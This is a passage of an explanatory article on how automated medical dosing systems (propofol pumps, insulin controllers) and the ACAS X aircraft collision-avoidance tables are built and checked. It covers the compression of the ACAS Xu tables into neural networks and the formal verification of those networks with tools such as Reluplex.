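
The legal article *Target-Controlled Infusions* (2016) reviewed the routes by which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could clear the pumps. OpenAnesthesia's undated teaching page *Target controlled systems and closed loop systems* says the pumps still lack US approval outside research. They appear not to have been approved for routine use by 2026. Interest in the technique continues, and TopMedTalk's *ANESTHESIOLOGY® 2026* (2026) features a Stanford anaesthetist discussing it at a conference in San Diego.

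The FDA did approve a different computer-controlled propofol system, SEDASYS, in 2013. It delivered the drug and monitored the patient during bowel and stomach examinations. The agency had rejected it in 2010 after anaesthesiologists raised safety concerns, according to Medtech Insight's *Ethicon Gains PMA For SEDASYS; Opens New Opportunity In GI Medicine*. Today's Medical Developments (2013) reports that users needed training in propofol's effects on the heart and breathing, and that the company had to run two studies after approval. Sales were poor, and the company withdrew the product in 2016.

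### Automated insulin pumps

The FDA has gone further with insulin, allowing a controller to change the dose while the patient is asleep at home. People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin and have to replace it all day. Too much insulin can lower their blood glucose enough to cause seizures, coma or death.

An ordinary insulin pump takes its background insulin rate for each hour from a small lookup table that the patient and doctor set beforehand. An automated system adds a sensor under the skin, which measures glucose about every five minutes, and a controller that adjusts the insulin after each reading.

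Control-IQ, made by the American company Tandem, predicts glucose half an hour ahead. In its standard mode, it increases background insulin if the prediction is above 160 milligrams per decilitre, reduces it below 112.5 and stops it below 70. If the prediction is above 180, it can also give an extra dose, at most once an hour.

Suppose predicted glucose is 210, one unit of insulin lowers this person's glucose by 50, and no earlier dose is still working. Reaching 110 would take (210 − 110)/50 = 2 units. The controller gives 60 per cent of that, or 1.2 units, and waits for more readings. Starting with less makes sense because the controller can give more insulin later but can't take any back. The user still has to enter the carbohydrate in each meal, and the dose will be wrong if that entry is wrong.

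The glucose sensor makes up for a good deal of error in the model. If 1.2 units of insulin is too little, the next readings will show it. A propofol pump, by contrast, has no measurement of the drug's level to correct its estimate.

The trial evidence is also clearer than for propofol. In *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes*, Brown and colleagues (2019) assigned 112 people to Control-IQ and 56 to a pump and sensor without automatic control. The share of time that glucose spent between 70 and 180 mg/dL rose from 61 to 71 per cent with Control-IQ and stayed at 59 per cent in the other group. The adjusted difference was 11 percentage points, or more than two and a half hours a day. Neither group had a severe episode of low glucose, but a six-month trial of 168 people could easily have missed a rare failure.

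### What the FDA requires of an insulin controller

In December 2019, the FDA created a category for controllers that work with other companies' pumps and sensors, the "interoperable automated glycemic controller". The special requirements don't prescribe an equation. The manufacturer has to provide, among other things:

- clinical data that represent the intended patients and the ways they will use the controller
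- a study showing that those patients can use it safely
- performance specifications for the connected sensor and pump, and a way to ensure that they meet them
- evidence that treatment stays safe when the devices lose contact and when they reconnect
- a stored record of commands, confirmations, malfunctions and alarms.

The requirement about lost contact has no equivalent for a printed table. If a phone sends a dose command and the connection drops before the pump confirms it, the controller must account for the dose without giving it twice.

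Developers also test controllers on simulated patients. In 2008 the FDA accepted a simulator from the universities of Virginia and Padua as a substitute for animal trials. A controller can run on it for many virtual days, with each dose changing the glucose readings used to calculate the next. This closed-loop verification checks the whole sequence of doses and glucose responses rather than one dose at a time. It can reveal when several reasonable doses add up to a dangerous total, but only if the virtual patients respond like real ones.

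### Reported failures

Several large recalls of insulin equipment had causes outside the main dosing calculation:

- In 2019, Medtronic recalled pumps, including an automated model, because a broken or missing ring could leave the insulin cartridge loose. It had received reports of 2,175 injuries and one death by the time the FDA announced the recall the next year.
- In 2023, Insulet corrected a phone app for its Omnipod 5 system. If a user changed a dose and typed the decimal point first, the app ignored it, so .20 units became 20.
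- In 2024, Tandem corrected an app that kept crashing and restarting. This drained the pump's battery, and the pump could shut down without the user expecting it. The FDA's notice listed 224 injuries.
- In 2025, Abbott warned that some of its glucose sensors gave falsely low readings, which can lead people or controllers to withhold insulin. It reported seven deaths worldwide that might have been connected.

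This doesn't prove that the dosing equations are sound. A slightly poor equation is harder to recognize than a broken ring, because the high and low glucose readings it produces look like an ordinary bad day with diabetes. Hospital pumps are also recalled often. The FDA's list of infusion pump recalls has more than sixty entries, many in the most serious class, but a count of recalls can't show how often pumps fail.

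### Hard limits

Many hospital pumps carry a drug library, a stored list of drugs with the permitted range for each. Fresenius Kabi, which sells a pump for target-controlled infusion, offers software to manage such libraries as part of a system for reducing dose errors. When a value falls outside the range, a soft limit triggers a warning that the user can override, while a hard limit blocks the value. Pharmacists and doctors can check this lookup table without time pressure, and it can stop a bad result even if no one knows where the calculation went wrong.

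Suppose the library sets a hard limit of 10 micrograms per millilitre on the propofol target. If someone types 30 instead of 3.0, the pump rejects the entry, which would have given a first dose of 479 milligrams. But if someone enters a weight of 90 kilograms instead of 70, the first dose rises from 48 milligrams to 62 and no limit stops it, because 90 kilograms is a possible weight. The tablet at Melbourne accepted the wrong figure of 262 tonnes for the same reason.

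A limit is independent of the dose calculation only if it doesn't use the same faulty input. Suppose the library allows at most 12 milligrams per kilogram per hour, and someone enters 100 kilograms for a patient who weighs 50. The pump will allow 1,200 milligrams per hour, which is 24 milligrams per kilogram at the patient's actual weight. A flat limit of 1,000 milligrams per hour would block that rate, but it would also block the Marsh model's opening rate of 1,120 for a patient who does weigh 100 kilograms.

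Insulin pumps have a maximum dose as well. A limit of 10 units would have blocked the dose when the Omnipod app turned .20 into 20, but not when it turned .5 into 5. A limit below 5 units would have blocked both, but it would also block doses that many adults need for an ordinary meal.

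## The aircraft collision-avoidance table: how it is computed and checked

The FAA's newer collision-avoidance system, ACAS X, relies on a very large table that computers fill in long before the flight. It uses a table because the best way to avoid another aircraft can't be calculated from a few equations, as a dose can in propofol pumps and insulin controllers. The best move depends on where both aircraft are, how fast they are flying and what both pilots do next, and there may be only seconds to choose it.

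The FAA designed ACAS X to succeed TCAS, the system that large passenger aircraft must carry. The FAA began work on TCAS after a series of mid-air collisions in the 1970s (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016, *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*). TCAS bases its advice on the geometry of flight paths, whereas ACAS X uses advice produced by an optimization program. The version for airliners gives only vertical instructions, such as "climb" or "do not descend". ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, can also order turns.

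The ACAS Xu turn table takes up gigabytes of memory, so researchers have trained neural networks to replace it. Because the same decision logic exists as both a lookup table and a learned model, it is an unusually good case for comparing the two. People usually judge the networks by how well they match the table, so it matters whether the table is right.

Both versions of ACAS X are designed to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

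### Calculating backward from the end of an encounter

ACAS X treats an encounter as a Markov decision process. In this kind of model, what happens next depends only on the current situation and the chosen action, plus chance. For the ACAS Xu turn table, the model consists of:

- states, each described by the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, both speeds, the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, and the previous advisory
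- five actions: "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed, a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second
- the probability of each possible next state after each action
- costs, which are very high for a near mid-air collision and low for an advisory, because unnecessary alerts disrupt the flight.

Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019), in *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*, give the equation for filling in such a table. They write it with rewards, but with costs it becomes

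Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × min Q(s′, a′)

Q(s, a), the total expected cost of taking action a in state s, is the immediate cost, c, plus the sum of the costs of all possible next states, s′, each multiplied by its probability, P. The equation takes the minimum because the system will choose the action, a′, with the lowest expected cost in the next state. The program starts at the end of the encounter, where the outcome is known, and works backward one step at a time.

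Suppose the penalty is 1,000 for a near mid-air collision and 10 for a turn. One step before the end, the aircraft are converging. Doing nothing leaves a 5 per cent chance of a near mid-air collision, for an expected penalty of 50. Turning lowers the chance to 1 per cent, for an expected penalty of 20: 10 from the remaining risk and 10 for the turn itself. The best action is therefore to turn.

One step earlier, doing nothing leads to the converging state with a probability of 30 per cent and otherwise to safety, so its expected cost is 0.3 × 20 = 6. Turning cuts the probability to 10 per cent but adds a cost of 10, which brings the expected cost to 10 + 0.1 × 20 = 12. Waiting has the lower expected cost because the system can still order a turn at the next step.

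During the flight, the software only has to find the current state, read the costs of the five actions and choose the cheapest. It needs the costs as well as the best action because its sensors are imperfect. Julian, Lopez and colleagues, in *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, explain that ACAS Xu considers several states that fit the sensor readings and weights their scores by how likely each state is. If there is a 60 per cent chance that the aircraft are in the earlier state of the example and a 40 per cent chance that they are already converging, then:

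- doing nothing costs 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 50 = 23.6
- turning costs 0.6 × 12 + 0.4 × 20 = 15.2.

The system orders a turn, even though the more likely state calls for waiting.

### The assumptions behind the costs

The probabilities come from a model of how pilots and aircraft behave, which can be wrong. In the converging state, suppose real pilots react so slowly that turning lowers the chance of a near mid-air collision only to 4.5 per cent. The penalty for turning is then 10 + 45 = 55, compared with 50 for doing nothing, so doing nothing becomes the better choice, but the table would still list turning.

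The airliner version assumes that a pilot starts to follow a first advisory within five seconds, though some pilots will take longer, and that the aircraft then accelerates vertically at a quarter of gravity or more.

The penalties also reflect a judgement about how many unnecessary alerts are worth accepting to prevent one near mid-air collision. In the simplified system that Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues built, the program tended to choose "clear of conflict" when a near mid-air collision was imminent and unavoidable, because an alert would have added a penalty without preventing anything. The researchers therefore replaced the table's advice for the last six seconds with its advice for six seconds before the aircraft meet.

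A perfect copy of the table, whether a neural network or another table, reproduces all of these assumptions. Propofol pumps that reproduced the Marsh model's constants exactly also reproduced its assumptions.

### Ninety million states in each table

Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, describe a grid with 10 values for the time until vertical separation is lost, 12 for each aircraft's speed, 41 for the distance and 39 for each of the two angles:

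10 × 12 × 12 × 41 × 39 × 39 = 89,799,840 states

Each of the five previous advisories has a separate table of 944 megabytes. The full set takes up about 4.7 gigabytes, so it is far too large to check by hand.

The grid is still quite coarse. If the 39 angles are evenly spaced around the circle, they are about 9.5 degrees apart. ACAS Xu uses the nearest grid point, so the angle can be off by up to 4.7 degrees. For an intruder ten nautical miles away, that is a sideways error of about 5,000 feet. The sideways error shrinks as the aircraft get closer.

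The stored table can also be a reduced version of a larger one. Julian, Lopez and colleagues report that the optimization for an earlier ACAS Xu table produced hundreds of gigabytes of scores. Engineers shrank the table by a factor of 180 by removing states where the scores changed smoothly, with little loss in performance. The researchers then compressed this reduced table with a neural network, so their "original" table was already an approximation.

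### Simulated encounters

The most direct way to test the table is to simulate encounters and count the near mid-air collisions and unnecessary alerts. Julian, Lopez and colleagues simulated 1.5 million encounters with different flight paths and sensor noise. Simulations can include details that a mathematical proof leaves out. Some studies have used recorded flights.

Simulations can miss rare failures. If a dangerous behaviour never appears in 1.5 million randomly chosen encounters, a tester can be 95 per cent confident only that it occurs in fewer than about two encounters per million. This limit applies to real flights only if the simulated encounters resemble real ones.

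Another approach is to calculate the probability of bad outcomes directly from the decision process, as von Essen and Giannakopoulou did in *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2014). This goes beyond simulation, but Jeannin and colleagues object that it relies on many of the same assumptions as ACAS X.

### Comparing the table with regions proved safe

In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) checked the airliner table against a separate model of how the aircraft move. They worked with the ACAS X development team on a version called run 13.

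For each advisory, the researchers calculated the path of an aircraft whose pilot does the least that the advisory requires. For example, a pilot told to climb at 1,500 feet per minute accelerates upward at a quarter of gravity until the aircraft reaches that rate, then holds it. The researchers imagined a disc with the dimensions of a near mid-air collision around the aircraft as it moves along this path. An intruder that stays below every position of the disc is safe, because a pilot who follows the advisory will be on the path or above it.

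The researchers used a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a mathematical proof, to show that no near mid-air collision can happen if every advisory meets this condition. They then turned the condition into inequalities that a computer can evaluate quickly for any state, which let them check every grid point without simulating what happens afterwards.

The airliner table consists of two smaller tables that the software reads one after the other. Together they define 648,591,384,375 combinations, and the researchers checked them all. They counted a state as a counterexample if the table's advisory failed the safety condition but another available advisory would have met it. Assuming that pilots take three seconds to react, they found 15,160,434,734 counterexamples, or 2.3 per cent. The other 97.7 per cent included states in which no advisory met the condition, so not all of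 them were safe.

In one counterexample, the aircraft are 4,000 feet apart horizontally and approaching head-on at 180 feet per second. The intruder is 1,200 feet higher and descending at 50 feet per second, while the aircraft with ACAS X is climbing at the same rate. If both continue, they reach the same altitude after 12 seconds, when they are still 1,840 feet apart horizontally. When they pass each other, after about 22 seconds, they are about 1,000 feet apart vertically.

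The table's advisory was "do not climb". A pilot who immediately obeys still climbs another 155 feet while levelling off. In 22.2 seconds the intruder descends 1,111 feet, to 89 feet above the pilot's starting altitude, and passes only 66 feet below the pilot's aircraft. The main cause was a poor estimate of when the aircraft would meet, and the developers began to improve that estimate.

Many of the counterexamples are less serious because ACAS X can change its advice a few seconds later. In their 2016 article, Jeannin and colleagues counted only states in which the first advisory could lead to a near mid-air collision that no later advisory was guaranteed to prevent, and in which a different first advisory would have avoided the problem. They found between 31.6 million and 898.7 million of these, at most 0.14 per cent of the states, depending on how quickly and strongly pilots respond.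 In one, both aircraft are descending, and the intruder is 300 feet higher and descending faster. The table advises maintaining the descent. After that, even the strongest descent advisory can't get the lower aircraft out of the way in time, but an early climb would have worked.

The check took about eight days on a cluster of ten computers. It is far more thorough than 1.5 million simulations, but the researchers assumed perfect sensors and an intruder that flies in a straight line, and they left out corrections that ACAS X makes during flight, such as those for nearby ground. *Formally Verified Next-generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2022) later extended this line of work by treating an encounter as a game.

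Jeannin and colleagues call their comparison a thorough test rather than a verification, because it covers only the grid points. The airliner version interpolates between them, which can produce an advisory that is not the best choice at any neighbouring grid point. Suppose the penalties at one point are 0 for climbing, 10 for descending and 4 for levelling off, and at the next point they are 10, 0 and 4. Levelling off is not the best action at either point, but halfway between them the penalties are 5, 5 and 4, so the system advises the pilot to level off. A check of the two grid points would not examine that advisory.

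### Ten properties written for the networks

Engineers can also write down what sensible advice looks like and search for exceptions. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) did this for 45 neural networks trained to imitate an ACAS Xu table. There was one network for each combination of five previous advisories and nine times until the loss of vertical separation. The paper lists ten properties, one of which requires the network to advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is sufficiently far away. Each property specifies a range of inputs, the required output and the networks to which it applies. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021) describes the properties as a sanity check.

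In April 2026, Boniol and colleagues reported testing the same ten properties on the ACAS Xu tables. They first converted each table into a decision diagram, a compact form that gives the same advisory for every stored state. Six properties held wherever they applied. The other four failed in at least one table:

| Property | Previous advisories it was written for | Previous advisories for which the table failed |
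|---|---|---|
| 1. If the intruder is distant and much slower, the cost of "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500 | All five | Clear of conflict, strong left, strong right |
| 2. In the same situation, "clear of conflict" never has the highest cost | The four turns | Clear of conflict, strong left, strong right |
| 5. If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advisory is "strong right" | Clear of conflict | Weak right, strong right |
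| 7. If vertical separation is large, the advisory is never a strong turn | Clear of conflict | Weak left, weak right |

Katz and colleagues wrote Property 7 for states in which the aircraft will not lose vertical separation for 100 seconds. When the previous advisory was a weak turn, the tables contain at least one such state in which a strong turn has the lowest cost. A strong turn seems excessive with that much time left, since an aircraft turning at 3 degrees per second would turn 300 degrees in 100 seconds.

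Either the table or the property could be wrong. The strong turn may reflect a risk that the person who wrote the property overlooked, or it may come from a coarse grid or a poorly chosen cost. Boniol and colleagues confirmed that the exceptions are really in the tables but did not trace their causes.

### Whether the table or the property is the specification

Boniol and colleagues ask whether the table or property 7 is the specification, but don't settle the question. If it is the table, a network that avoids the strong turn has made a mistake, and an exact copy of the table passes verification. If it is property 7, the table and any exact copy of it are wrong.

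Katz and colleagues had already answered this question in two ways. Property 2 failed in 35 of the 36 networks they tested. They later judged the failures acceptable because the networks tend to repeat the previous advisory, so they kept the networks' behaviour and gave up the written rule. Property 8 says that after a "weak left" advisory, with large vertical separation, the next advisory should be either "weak left" or "clear of conflict". One network broke this rule and also disagreed with the table, so they treated the rule and the table as correct and planned to retrain the network.

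Neither the table nor the properties should be the final authority, because the table is optimal for a simplified model and the properties are engineers' expectations about a few situations. A conflict is useful because it shows people where to look. Someone with knowledge of flying has to decide which is wrong. That decision is part of validation, and comparing a table with its copy cannot replace it.

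The conflict is also smaller than Boniol and colleagues suggest when they write that the tables violate several properties previously shown to hold for the networks. Properties 5 and 7 hold in the "clear of conflict" table, the only table they were written for. Katz and colleagues never proved property 7 for its one network, because their program ran out of time. They also found that property 2 usually failed. That leaves property 1, which they proved for 41 networks and could not settle for the other four.

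The result for property 1 is hard to interpret because properties 1 and 2 concern the costs of actions, but the decision diagrams store only the chosen advisory. Boniol and colleagues do not explain how they used the diagrams to test a limit of 1,500 on a cost. They may have tested a related statement about the advisory instead.

Even a table that satisfied all ten properties could allow a collision. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, point out that properties of a single output do not account for how the aircraft responds or what the system advises next. Property 3, for example, requires a turn when an intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet straight ahead and approaching. At the speeds it specifies, the two aircraft close at 1,940 feet per second or more and meet in less than a second. In that time, an aircraft in a strong turn would move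 about 22 feet sideways, far too little to avoid a near mid-air collision if both are at the same altitude.

### Different versions of the table

The tables in the 2026 study are almost certainly not the ones used to train the published networks. Julian, Lopez and colleagues describe a table behind early neural-network work with 120 million states, counting all five previous advisories. The tables that Boniol and colleagues tested have about 449 million in total. They also have ten values for the time until the loss of vertical separation, while the published networks cover nine.

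Boniol and colleagues cite the ACAS Xu standard, which the European standards body EUROCAE published in December 2020. Katz and colleagues had tested the networks more than three years earlier, and Bak and Tran describe those networks as a compression of an early prototype.

Therefore, if a property holds in a network but fails in one of the newer tables, the network may still have copied its own table accurately, because the designers may have changed the grid, the penalties or the aircraft model after that table was made. The same uncertainty affects the study's figures for how often the networks and tables agree. To separate copying errors from design changes, researchers would have to test the properties on the earlier table as well.

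## Replacing the collision-avoidance table with a neural network

The ACAS Xu table that engineers first tried to replace with a neural network took up more than two gigabytes. A modern computer can hold that much, but many aircraft carry older hardware, and certifying new hardware for flight is slow and expensive. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) judged that a replacement smaller than 120 megabytes would fit on the older hardware.

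Researchers compared several ways to shrink the table. Linear regression, which predicts each cost as a weighted sum of the inputs, did about as badly as guessing the average cost every time. A decision tree, which sorts states with a series of threshold tests, disagreed with the table's advisory in more than 6 per cent of states even at 100 megabytes. A neural network with about 600,000 parameters needed only 2.4 megabytes and disagreed with the table in 2 per cent of states.

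A network of this kind consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up with a constant, and outputs the total if it is positive or zero if it is not:

output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The network takes in the seven quantities that describe an encounter, such as the distance to the other aircraft, and its last layer outputs a cost for each of the five actions. The weights start random. During training, a program runs the table's states through the network, compares the predicted costs with the stored ones, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Training went through the whole table 1,200 times and took four days on four graphics processors.

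### An unequal penalty for errors

The usual training penalty is the square of the difference between the predicted and true values. It treats errors of +0.6 and −0.6 the same, but in collision avoidance the direction of an error can change the advice. Suppose the table scores a left turn at 10 and a right turn at 11, and the system advises the turn with the lower score. One network predicts 10.6 for left and 10.4 for right, and another predicts 9.4 for left and 11.6 for right. Every prediction is off by 0.6, so both networks have a total penalty of 0.72. But the first network would advise a right turn, while the second would agree with the table and advise a left turn.

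The engineers therefore increased the penalty when the network overestimates the cost of the best action or underestimates the cost of any other. The multiplier for the best action is four times the multiplier for the others, because every state has one best action and four others. With illustrative multipliers of 40 and 10, the first network's penalty becomes 40 × 0.36 + 10 × 0.36 = 18, while the second network's stays at 0.72.

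With the ordinary penalty, the network matched the table in only 72 to 74 per cent of the states where the table called for a turn. The unequal penalty raised this to 90 to 94 per cent.

The unequal penalty does little to preserve the order of the other actions. Julian, Lopez and colleagues found that the network changed the best action in about 2 per cent of states, but changed the ranking of the best two in 24 per cent. This can affect the final advice because ACAS Xu averages costs over several states that fit its sensor readings, and an action that ranks second in every state can have the lowest average cost.

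### From one network to 45

The first full test, in 2016, used a single large network. Julian, Lopez and colleagues reported that it cut memory use by a factor of 1,000. In 1.5 million simulated encounters, near mid-air collisions fell from 15.5 per 100,000 with the table to 12.7 with the network. Alerts became slightly less common, as did reversals, in which the system changes the direction of its advice. The simulations concentrated on near misses, so the researchers cautioned that the reduction in alerts might not hold in a broader range of traffic.

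The network can do better than the table it copies because the table has to round each sensor reading to the nearest grid point, while the network can use the exact reading. Suppose the table scores a turn 8 points better than "clear of conflict" when the intruder is 10,000 feet away, and 2 points worse at the next grid point, 12,000 feet. With rounding, the system orders a turn at any distance up to 11,000 feet. A network that interpolates linearly between the two grid points would score the options equally at 11,600 feet, so it would order the turn 600 feet sooner. In one simulated encounter, the network gave its first alert seven seconds before the table did and avoided a near mid-air collision.

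The large network was about 50 times slower than the table, which mattered because ACAS Xu may have to evaluate several states for each of 30 intruders within a second. The engineers tried deleting the least important connections, but they could remove only about 60 per cent before the advice changed substantially, and that did not make the network fast enough.

They then divided the work among 45 small networks of about 11,000 parameters each, one for each combination of previous advisory and time until the loss of vertical separation. Together the small networks use about as much memory as the large one, but the software runs only one for each state, which made it about 3 per cent faster than the table.

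The first set of small networks was less safe than the table. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen tested it and two improved versions in 10 million encounters, using an updated table:

| System | Near mid-air collisions per 100,000 encounters | Encounters with an alert | Encounters with a reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updated table | 14.7 | 67.1% | 2.70% |
| 45 networks, first version | 18.5 | 56.7% | 4.75% |
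| With one penalty calculated separately | 15.6 | 61.0% | 4.35% |
| Also trained on adjusted costs | 14.5 | 65.1% | 3.14% |

The first improvement dealt with a penalty in the table for ending an alert while the aircraft are still on course to pass within 4,000 feet of each other. It starts abruptly at the edge of a region, and a small network has trouble reproducing such a jump, so the engineers removed the penalty from the training data and used a fixed formula to add it back during flight. If the intruder is 10,000 feet ahead and 3,000 feet to one side, and the aircraft approach on parallel paths at 500 feet per second, they will pass after 20 seconds at a distance of 3,000 feet, so the penalty for ending the alert applies.

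The other improvement was to retrain the networks to match the advice that the table gives after the flight software adjusts the costs. The unequal training penalty had widened the gap between the best action and the next best, so these adjustments had been changing the network's advice less often than the table's.

The final network was about as safe as the table. It had 0.2 fewer near mid-air collisions per 100,000 encounters, a difference small enough to be chance, and it still reversed its advice more often than the table did.

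### Checking one output at a time

*Reluplex* presents a program of the same name that can prove a network's output obeys a rule for every input in a given range, which simulation cannot do. The program searches for an input that breaks the rule and either finds one or proves that none exists.

A network with one input, x, and two units shows how this works:

h₁ = max(0, x)
h₂ = max(0, −x)
y = h₁ + h₂

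Suppose x can be anything from −1 to 1, and the rule is that the output, y, must never exceed 1. The formulas aren't linear because of the max, but each unit has two linear cases. It is either active, and passes its input on unchanged, or inactive, and outputs zero. That gives four combinations:

| h₁ | h₂ | Inputs for which this happens | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Inactive | 0 to 1 | x |
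| Inactive | Active | −1 to 0 | −x |
| Active | Active | Only 0 | 0 |
| Inactive | Inactive | Only 0 | 0 |

A program can use the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving linear inequalities, to look for an output above 1 in each row. It finds none, so the rule holds.

The number of combinations doubles with each added unit. Two units have four combinations, ten have 1,024, and the 300 units of a published ACAS Xu network have about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far too many to check individually.

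Reluplex avoids most of this work by splitting a unit into its two cases only when it has to. It treats each unit's input and output as separate variables and lets them disagree for a while. Suppose it has to find an x between 0 and 1 for which y is at least 0.5. It starts with every variable at zero and then makes corrections:

1. The output y is too low, so the program raises it to 0.5.
2. Since y is the sum of h₁ and h₂, it raises h₁ to 0.5.
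3. The input of the first unit is still 0, which doesn't fit an output of 0.5, so the program raises that input to 0.5.
4. That input is x, so x becomes 0.5 and the input of the second unit becomes −0.5. The second unit's output is already 0, which is correct for a negative input.

All the equations now hold, and the program has found x = 0.5 without splitting either unit. It also calculates limits on each unit's input. If the input must be positive throughout the range being checked, the unit is always active and needs no split. In the ACAS Xu networks, after about a tenth of the units were split, the rest often needed no splitting.

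Katz and colleagues gave eight simple questions about the networks to several general-purpose solvers, with a limit of four hours each. The best solver answered three. Reluplex answered all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on any one. The ten properties that engineers expect of the system were much harder to check. Property 6 took Reluplex 50 hours for a single network, and property 1 took about 110 hours for the 41 networks on which it finished.

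Clever programming can't remove this difficulty altogether. Katz and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Their proof turns logic puzzles into networks. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are each 1 for true or 0 for false, then

1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

equals 1 when at least one of them is true and 0 otherwise. Combining many such units gives a network that can represent any puzzle of a well-known type. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on all those puzzles too, and computer scientists have looked for such a method for decades without success.

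Reluplex can also check advice against the motion of the aircraft. Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues used it on a simplified system for vertical manoeuvres, looking for advice that could lead to an unavoidable near mid-air collision when safer advice was available. They divided the problem into 42,032 queries, and 3,957 produced a counterexample. Some of these counterexamples may be harmless, because the researchers had to replace curved boundaries with straight lines and deliberately made the unsafe regions slightly too large. The count also doesn't show how many came from a network's errors in copying the policy and how many from flaws in the policy itself.

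### When a proof ignores rounding

A proof usually treats numbers as exact, but a computer stores only a limited number of digits. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and rounds after every addition. A network calculates the cost of a turn as 1.00 + 0.006 and the cost of "clear of conflict" as 1.00 + 0.004 + 0.004. The exact totals are 1.006 and 1.008, so a correct proof would show that the network chooses the turn, which has the lower cost. But the computer rounds the first total up to 1.01. In the second sum, it rounds 1.004 down to 1.00 after each addition, so the total stays at 1.00 and the computer chooses "clear of conflict".

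Real computers keep many more digits, so this can happen only when two costs are almost equal. But different hardware can do the additions in a different order, so the same network can give different advice on different machines.

The verifier can make rounding errors too. Exact arithmetic would make Reluplex at least ten times slower, so it uses ordinary computer arithmetic, measures the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and rebuilds its equations if the error is too large. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee a correct result. According to Jia and Rinard, another team found that Reluplex occasionally reported false counterexamples. Engineers can expose a false counterexample by running the network on it, but they have no similar way to find a real one that the verifier missed.

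Jia and Rinard avoid both problems in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* by rounding the inputs before they reach the network. Each input goes to the nearest value on a fixed list, so the network can receive only a limited number of combinations. In their example there are 32 distances, 41 directions to the intruder, 41 headings and four speeds for each aircraft:

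32 × 41 × 41 × 4 × 4 = 860,672

A program can run the network on every combination of inputs and record its advice. If the program uses the same software and hardware as the aircraft, or an accurate simulation of them, the results include any rounding errors. On a single processor core, the check took 0.38 seconds for a network with 250 units and 0.87 seconds for one with 700. Rounding the inputs slowed the network by about 2 per cent.

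Jia and Rinard ran this check on new networks, which they trained on a table from a simplified open-source system. They did not check the published ACAS Xu networks because regulatory restrictions prevented the developers from sharing the original table.

### How large a network a verifier can handle

The amount of computation exhaustive checking takes depends mainly on the number of inputs. It works for collision avoidance because each network has only five inputs. A picture of 100 black or white pixels has about 10³⁰ possible versions, which is too many to run even the smallest network on.

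Programs that instead analyse the network's internal calculations can handle continuous inputs, but they slow down on larger networks. In Jia and Rinard's test, a verifier called ReluVal took 0.6 seconds to check one property on the 250-unit network and 171 seconds on the 700-unit network.

The time a proof takes also depends on the range of inputs it covers. For one encounter, Katz and colleagues proved in six seconds that no change of up to 0.01 in any of a network's inputs, on the network's own scale, would alter its advice. Extending the proof to changes of up to 0.1 took four hours. A report that a tool has verified a network of a certain size therefore means little without the property proved and the range of inputs covered.

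Some verifiers save time by calculating approximate limits instead of examining every case. In the two-unit example, h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1, so the verifier calculates that y is at most 2. This limit is too loose to prove that y never exceeds 1, although that is true. The verifier can split the range at zero and try again, but each split adds computation.

Verifiers have improved since Reluplex. According to Jia and Rinard, by 2020 one verifier could settle each case of the first four properties within ten minutes, and it finished property 7, on which Reluplex had run out of time, in 1.7 hours. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the method to convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition. It cites the ACAS Xu results as a sign that Reluplex could verify real-world networks. But each ACAS Xu network has only 300 units and five inputs, so the results are weak evidence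 about much larger networks.

Another limit, according to Boniol and colleagues (2026), is that network verifiers typically handle only a separate range for each input, so they can't easily check a rule about all encounters in which the intruder is slower than the other aircraft. Some tools do have this limit, but Reluplex accepts any linear inequality, including one that compares two speeds.

### Checking whole encounters

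Rules about single outputs can't rule out a collision, so Bak and Tran used closed-loop verification on the 45 published networks, working backward from collisions:

1. They divided all possible near mid-air collisions into 1,267,200 groups by position, speed, heading and last command.
2. For each group, the program calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
3. It rounded those earlier states, ran the networks on them, and kept only the states in which a network would have given the required command.
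4. It repeated this until no earlier states remained or the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, about ten nautical miles, where the system is not yet active.

If the program gets back to that distance, it has found a complete path from a safe start to a near mid-air collision. Bak and Tran then replayed the encounter without rounding to make sure that the original networks failed too.

The test conditions were as easy as possible for the networks, with perfect sensors, aircraft that respond to every command immediately, and intruders that fly straight at a constant speed. The program still found real failures, usually within a minute.

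In one encounter, a fast intruder approached a slow aircraft. The network commanded a turn as soon as the intruder came within range, but the aircraft couldn't get clear in time. Bak and Tran suggest extending the system's range or adding a "do not turn" command. A second failure is more worrying because the aircraft was already moving out of the path of a faster intruder behind it when the network turned it back into danger. In a third encounter, the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the near mid-air collision, just as the direction to the intruder changed from −180 to 180 degrees. Those two angles are the same direction, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range.

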